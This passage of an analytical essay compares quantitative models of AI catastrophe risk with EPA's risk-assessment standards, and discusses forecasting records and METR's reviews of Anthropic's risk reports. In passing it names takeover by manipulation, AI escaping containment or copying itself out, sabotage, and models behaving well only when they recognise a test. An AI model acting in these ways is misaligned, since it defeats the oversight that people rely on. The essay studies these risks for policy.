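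A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. The Alignment Newsletter, a publication that summarised research in the field, treated Carlsmith's 5% as a lower bound because his six claims add a fair number of assumptions. His fourth premise, for example, requires more than a trillion dollars of damage before humanity loses power. Participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model thought this requirement fitted some scenarios badly, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

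*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a way of keeping track of such omissions. Let E be a permanent existential outcome and C a specified catastrophe that might lead to it. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

The first term is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the probability that humanity then fails to avoid the permanent outcome. This doesn't assume that the two events are independent. An analyst who leaves out the second term treats it as zero and should say so. In Carlsmith's model, the second term would include any permanent loss of human power that didn't begin with a trillion dollars of damage.

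In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied to the objection about stages. He agreed that long chains raise questions, but argued that refusing to divide a claim into parts can hide how many things have to be true. He also added an appendix with fewer premises, in both positive and negative forms. His reply is reasonable, because people who give one overall number still rely on some story about how the catastrophe happens, and others can't criticise its steps unless they are stated. But it doesn't address the missing routes, which a shorter chain can also omit.

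Bates's survey provides a small test, because it asked people for the overall probability as well as the six steps.

| Group | Asked directly | Product of the six average answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

The product is lower in both groups, as the critics would predict, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. The same people answered both questions, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The test also can't show which answer is closer to the truth.

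Starting from survival doesn't remove the sensitivity to inputs. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research;
- powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

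Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Each safeguard's probability of working assumes that the previous ones have failed, as in Carlsmith's chain. If each has a 90% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 0.01%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 6.25%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 66%. Between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these cases, a ninefold difference in the chance of failure at each step becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the probability of destruction.

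Cappelen and colleagues think the most optimistic inputs are unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. They support this by arguing about the individual safeguards, and multiplying the probabilities adds little to their case. Their calculations also contain the kind of error that EPA's documentation rule helps reviewers catch. They report a risk between 24% and 81% for somebody who gives each of the four safeguards a 5% to 25% chance of working. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

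Bates tested a different model structure, as EPA recommends, by merging some of the steps. The shorter chain gave fewer extremely low results, but the headline average hardly changed. This suggests that the average doesn't depend much on the exact number of steps. Nobody has run the same simulation with a different list of routes to catastrophe, so we don't know how much that would change the result.

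### Which average should a reader use?

Bates's 1.6% is much lower than the survey's direct answers mainly because Bates used the geometric mean of odds rather than the arithmetic mean. To calculate it, one converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. For 1% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 9%.

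The same survey gives four different totals, depending on the average and on whether the computer mixes different people's answers.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's six answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Answers from different people mixed | 1.6% | 9.7% |

Changing which average is used changes the total by a factor of six or more, while mixing the answers reduces it by less than half. Both choices lower the headline figure. The contest's organisers gave 3% as an example of a probability low enough to change their plans substantially. Only the totals in the left-hand column are below 3%.

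There is a good argument for using the geometric mean when several forecasters estimate the same event. It is sensitive to the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which is large for anybody offering odds but barely changes the arithmetic mean. Supporters also point to large comparisons of past forecasts in which the geometric mean did better than the arithmetic mean or the median.

But Bates describes the simulated results as possible worlds, some with a low risk and some with a high one, so the overall probability must be the arithmetic mean of their risks. If a coin toss decides whether a person faces a 1% or a 50% risk of death, their risk before the toss is 25.5%. In Bates's results, about 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50% or more. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%.

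When critics raised this, Bates answered that the choice of average was secondary and that the shape of the distribution was the main finding. The shape can matter, because a government might want one plan if the risk is tiny and another if it is large, and it might pay for research to find out which is true. But the research is worth paying for only if it can distinguish the two cases, and the survey doesn't show that it can.

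MTAIR's makers explained why more uncertainty seems to make the world safer in these models. For any two uncertain quantities,

mean of (X × Y) = mean of X × mean of Y + covariance of X and Y

If the two factors are independent, their covariance is zero, and the mean of their product doesn't depend on how uncertain either of them is. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, each with a probability of 50%. The probability of catastrophe is then 25%. Now suppose each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four equally likely results are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is 9%. When the MTAIR project added more and more uncertainty to Carlsmith's inputs, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed.

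Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have found no signs of alien civilisations. The effect is real in their case because they wanted the probability that the number of civilisations is zero, which depends on the low end of the distribution. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires the mean instead.

The result also depends on how experts' answers are combined. Suppose one expert gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 90%. Their totals are one in a million and 53%, which average about 27%. If a computer instead draws each step from either expert at random, the average falls to 1.6%, because most draws mix steps from the optimist and the pessimist. Drawing each step separately makes sense if the experts' errors on different steps are unrelated, but not if one expert is more worried about AI throughout,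 which a commenter on the essay said is how researchers actually disagree.

Bates agreed that correlation was the essay's biggest limitation, but found only modest correlations in the survey, mostly involving the step about alignment. In the table, keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to 17.3%, so the correlations are too large to ignore, though they matter less than the choice of average.

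For a decision based on expected losses, 17.3% is the best of the four summaries of what these people believed. It reflects the beliefs of 42 volunteers from communities already interested in AI risk, so it isn't a measurement of the risk. An official could also keep the 42 answers separate, as EPA did with the answers from its twelve experts on air pollution.

### Newer work

Research on modelling AI risk has moved towards the methods of nuclear safety. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to combine fault trees and event trees with probabilities for each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, covers the same tools but notes that for catastrophic risks, researchers dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main inputs. The bow-tie model has both problems. A fault tree for a reactor, by contrast, uses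 failure records for pumps and valves, and engineers broadly agree on which ones matter.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) starts from measured behaviour. It scores AI models on several factors and multiplies the scores to measure how close a model is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. The researchers then simulated long-term scenarios in contained environments. The outcomes had a correlation of 0.57 with the scores, so the scores explain about a third of the variation in the outcomes.

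This is more evidence than any of the four earlier models has, because other researchers can repeat the measurements and the scores could have failed to predict anything. But the result is a score, not a probability. To estimate the chance of a real catastrophe, an analyst would still have to judge how closely the contained simulations match the outside world and how often the dangerous conditions would arise there.

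## What would an acceptable assessment of a risk without data require?

Analysts could bring models of AI catastrophe much closer to meeting EPA's conditions just by reporting their work better, but three of the conditions also require evidence that nobody has.

| Condition | What analysts could do now | What missing evidence prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and scope | Define the outcome, the date and the AI systems covered | Nothing |
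| 2. Documentation | Publish the model and the source of every input | Showing that the data represent the event |
| 3. Sensitivity analysis | Vary all the inputs together; try other routes to catastrophe | Nothing, for the routes somebody has thought of |
| 4. Dependence | Try several assumptions and report each result | Knowing which assumption is right |
| 5. Distributions | Plot each one and label it as judgment | Justifying its width and shape |
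| 6. Numerical stability | Repeat the simulation | Nothing |
| 7. Point estimate | Run the model once with the best guesses | Nothing |

The eighth condition, on toxicity values, has no direct counterpart. But analysts face a similar problem whenever they borrow a number with assumptions built into it. A probability of catastrophe by 2070, for example, doesn't belong in a calculation that runs to 2100.

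An honest analyst could overcome many of the obstacles in the right-hand column. EPA asks for a discussion of how well the data represent the population, and the analyst could write that they don't represent it at all. EPA also asks analysts to account for "moderate to strong" dependence, and running the model under several assumptions arguably does that. The main obstacle is the proviso about adequate data, which disclosure cannot satisfy.

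*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) offers a procedure that would help with the middle column. Assessors sample systematically from the possible hazards, which makes them less likely to overlook a route to catastrophe. They then trace the links between causes and harms in both directions, estimate the risks, and document their reasoning in a workbook. This would make an assessment easier to check. But the assessors still have to supply the estimates where there are no data, so two teams could follow every step and get very different answers.

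### Why a percentile doesn't suit a single event

When a Superfund manager chooses a percentile of a risk distribution, they are deciding how unusual a person to protect. A global AI catastrophe would happen once, to everybody, so a distribution for its probability describes only uncertainty, and its 95th percentile does not correspond to any person.

Suppose one analyst is sure that the probability of catastrophe is 5%. A second thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is fairly safe, with a 0.5% probability of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is very dangerous, with a 45.5% probability.

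| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 0.5% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 45.5% |
| Mean | 5% | 5% |

An official who wants to minimise expected losses needs only the mean. If a safety measure costs C and cuts the probability of catastrophe by a fraction r, and a catastrophe would cost L, the measure is worth taking when

C < r × mean probability × L

If the measure works equally well whether AI is safe or dangerous, the two analysts should make the same decision. But the second analyst's risk would count as nine times the first's under a rule based on the 95th percentile, and as a tenth of the first's under a rule based on the median.

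The mean still depends heavily on the upper tail. The dangerous case contributes 4.55 percentage points of the second analyst's 5% mean. If that analyst gave it a 5% chance instead of 10%, the mean would fall to about 2.8%, although the median would stay at 0.5%.

The spread matters for some other decisions, such as whether to pay for research. It also matters if humanity takes the same unknown risk twice. The first analyst's probability of at least one catastrophe is then 9.8%. The second's is lower, at 7.9%, because in the dangerous case both attempts often end in catastrophe.

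Financial measures of extreme loss don't solve the problem. Perrier uses value at risk, the loss that an organisation has a chosen probability of not exceeding, and expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. For an all-or-nothing catastrophe, the value at risk at the 95% level is zero if the probability of catastrophe is 4%, and the total loss if it is 6%. Expected shortfall changes more gradually, from 80% of the total loss to all of it, but it is the same for a probability of 6% as for one of 60%.

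### Modelling narrower harms

Analysts can avoid some of these difficulties by studying harms that happen often. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use AI. The work comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and several other organisations. It covers nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. In each one,

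expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers first estimated each factor assuming that attackers get little or no help from AI. They used police and government reports, data from security companies, and past cases. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each of the nine models. To estimate the probability of success, they divided an attack into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. An attacker has to complete every step, so they estimated the probability of each step assuming that the attacker had completed the previous one.

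They then had to estimate how AI would change these numbers, using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems for AI systems. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a puzzle of a given difficulty.

Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. They considered one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each expert gave a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence for each of up to 50 combinations of factor and difficulty. The experts discussed their answers at an online workshop and then gave a second set.

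This took too long to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers instead used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The Monte Carlo simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time, so it doesn't mix an optimist's answers with a pessimist's, as the simulation behind Bates's 1.6% does. The shared benchmarks also capture some of the dependence between steps, since a more capable AI system would help with several steps.

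With the best AI systems of October 2025, the expected loss was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for the amateur fraudster. If AI could solve every problem in the two benchmarks, the expected losses would be even higher. This second case is probably closer to the present, because AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

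The language model was a questionable substitute for the experts. In the ransomware scenario that both assessed, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

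In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones for a world without AI. This can lower an average even if the likeliest value stays the same. For quantities, the simulation used a distribution with

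mean = (lowest + 4 × likeliest + highest) / 6

If the range is 1–21 and the most likely value is 2, the mean is 5. Narrowing the range to 1–3 lowers the mean to 2. Some of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore come from the language model giving ranges that are too narrow.

The human answers had problems too. One expert's value for an AI-assisted attack was only a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting figure. Experts whose answers are far from the group's should usually give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

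These models meet EPA's conditions better than the models of catastrophe do. Real attacks inform the starting estimates, and future records of attacks and losses could show whether the projected totals are roughly right. The estimated effect of AI is harder to test because nobody can observe the same year without AI.

The weakest part of the models is the link between benchmark scores and real attacks, for which there are no objective data. The models also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI, leave out improvements in defence, and can't cover entirely new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and set priorities.

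Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scarce data and rapid change are major problems even in cybersecurity, which is supposed to be one of the easier cases. Analysts often fall back on scores for how severe a software flaw is, which largely leave out how likely anyone is to exploit it.

A model of ransomware could supply evidence for part of a chain of events leading to human extinction, but increasing the damage in the model would not make it a model of extinction. For example, measurements of how well AI breaks into protected networks would be a better basis for estimating whether it could escape containment than the informal role-playing experiments behind the bow-tie model.

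### Scoring forecasters on AI

When analysts can't measure a step, they can at least ask people who have forecast related events well. This is the idea behind Cooke's performance weights, and analysts can test forecasters on the many questions about AI progress that will be answered within a few years.

The largest test so far began in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Participants debated for months and could earn money for persuasive arguments, but the two groups' estimates hardly moved closer together.

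In 2025 the institute checked the predictions that had come due. Four concerned AI progress, and both groups had expected it to be slower. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. For example, the superforecasters had put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

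The experts thought that result was 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so they deserve more credit on this question. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and the institute found no clear relationship between a person's accuracy and their estimate of the long-term risk. Weighting forecasts by each person's accuracy would therefore not have settled the disagreement about extinction.

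Another of the institute's panels made a similar mistake about biology. Its biosecurity experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests in 2025 showed that it already had.

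That panel shows why conditional forecasts are useful. A single estimate of the risk would have become outdated, and no one could have said by how much. The experts had also stated what they would believe if AI passed the test, so a reader could replace 0.3% with 1.5%. The second figure is still a judgment, and good evidence about the test doesn't show that the fivefold increase is right.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress may not be underestimating the risk of catastrophe. Faster progress makes dangerous systems more likely to exist by a given date, but it is little evidence of whether people could control them. A forecaster could, for example, be right about AI's results in mathematics contests and wrong about control, or the reverse.

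Nobody can usefully score the forecasts of extinction themselves, either. If humanity survives until 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%. The ratio is only 1.03, so survival would barely favour the superforecasters. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A useful panel would have to forecast intermediate events, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside computer without permission, and explain in advance how each would change its estimate of the risk of extinction.

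### Does the decision hold across the range?

An official may not need to settle the disagreement. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, about nine years of world output, and a safety measure would cut its probability by a tenth. The table compares three measures with different costs, using the tournament's two median estimates as the ends of the range. The other figures are invented.

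| Cost of the measure | Probability at which it breaks even | Worth taking at 0.38%? | Worth taking at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 1% | No | Yes |
| $5 trillion | 5% | No | No |

An official could accept the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive one without deciding whose estimate of the probability is right. Only the decision on the $1 trillion measure, which falls between them, requires a better estimate. Probability boxes use the same reasoning, and EPA's 1997 policy allows for it by applying the spirit of the conditions to other ways of analysing uncertainty as well as Monte Carlo.

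The range is hard to choose. Many people in each group gave answers lower or higher than the two medians, so the medians are not real bounds. Some answers in the larger survey of AI researchers were as low as 0%. At that probability, no measure that takes any money or effort is worthwhile, so if the range started at 0%, a rule that required agreement at both ends would always reject action. An analyst therefore has to defend the lower limit as well as the upper one.

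The range also has to reflect uncertainty in the other inputs. If the safety measure might cut the probability by only a hundredth, its benefit at the lower estimate falls to $38 billion, and even the cheapest measure fails. Officials will often know less about how well a measure works than about what it costs. The effectiveness of a treaty or a new safety technique may be as hard to estimate as the risk.

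Shorter time horizons might narrow the range, but less than one would hope. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put confident limits on the risk of losing control of AI even over months.

### An argument with outside reviewers

AI companies have mostly argued about risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that its own models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It divides the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide from the company. Another is that misalignment that is severe and present in all situations but unknown to Anthropic, the most worrying kind, is "very unlikely". A later claim is that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

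This format has a clear advantage over a chain of probabilities, because each claim comes with its evidence and an outsider can challenge it separately. But the headings alone can be read very differently. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, the probability of severe misalignment that gets past the safeguards is 0.3%. If the words mean 10% and 60%, it is 4%, or 13 times as high. Neither figure is the probability of a catastrophe, since a misaligned model may be unable to cause one.

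Dependence between pieces of evidence is a problem here too. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of those models. If these were independent, together they could justify "very unlikely", but a single flaw could weaken several of them. One possible flaw, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If models behave well only when they recognise a test, the evidence from both the earlier models and the current ones could be misleading.

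METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

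So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. A single probability could not have shown that difference, which matters as the models improve. If they are safe because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason will weaken, and an official who relied on the word "low" would have no warning.

The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Still, a reader can't know how often a company with a veto would use it on a more damaging review. EPA's staff have much more power over a company that submits a Superfund assessment, because they can reject the assessment.

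Another METR review from 2026 suggests that outside scrutiny can identify weak arguments even when the reviewer accepts the conclusion. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging work was very low, but considered several supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about a released model, but a company won't have such evidence when it decides whether to release the next one.

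In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems that automate AI research. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report and draws on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

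Reviews like these can find weak reasoning, but they can't supply a missing measurement. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, researchers can't easily tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to pass. She argues that safety standards can't depend on judgments whose basis outsiders can't examine. EPA's reviewers, by contrast, share an exposure equation with the company whose work they check, and both sides know what a soil sample measures.

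### Should the assessment include a number?

Critics of numerical estimates can point to the bow-tie model, whose narrow interval could mislead a government that didn't notice the assumption of independence behind it. People also tend to repeat a headline figure without its warnings. Murray and colleagues tell readers not to base decisions on their exact results, but they can't control how people use those results once they are public.

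Murray and colleagues nevertheless argue for publishing numbers, because experts can then see where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "low" may think they agree when one means 0.1% and the other 5%. The researchers also criticise AI companies' usual practice of introducing safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Without an estimate of the risk, a company can't say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

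An official who leaves out a number still makes a judgment about it. With the invented figures above, an official who rejects the $1 trillion measure because of its expected costs and benefits is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 1%. If the official never states that figure, nobody can challenge it. EPA's decision to stop putting a dollar value on cleaner air raises the same problem.

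This argument applies only when officials base a decision on expected losses. An official might instead reject the measure because it is unfair or illegal, and that decision wouldn't imply any probability. But when the size of the risk is the reason for a decision, the official should give the range of probabilities that would justify it. A range is easier to defend than a precise estimate, and critics can still test it. If the decision is justified only when the probability is below 1%, someone who thinks it is 3% would know that they disagree with the official and could ask for the evidence.
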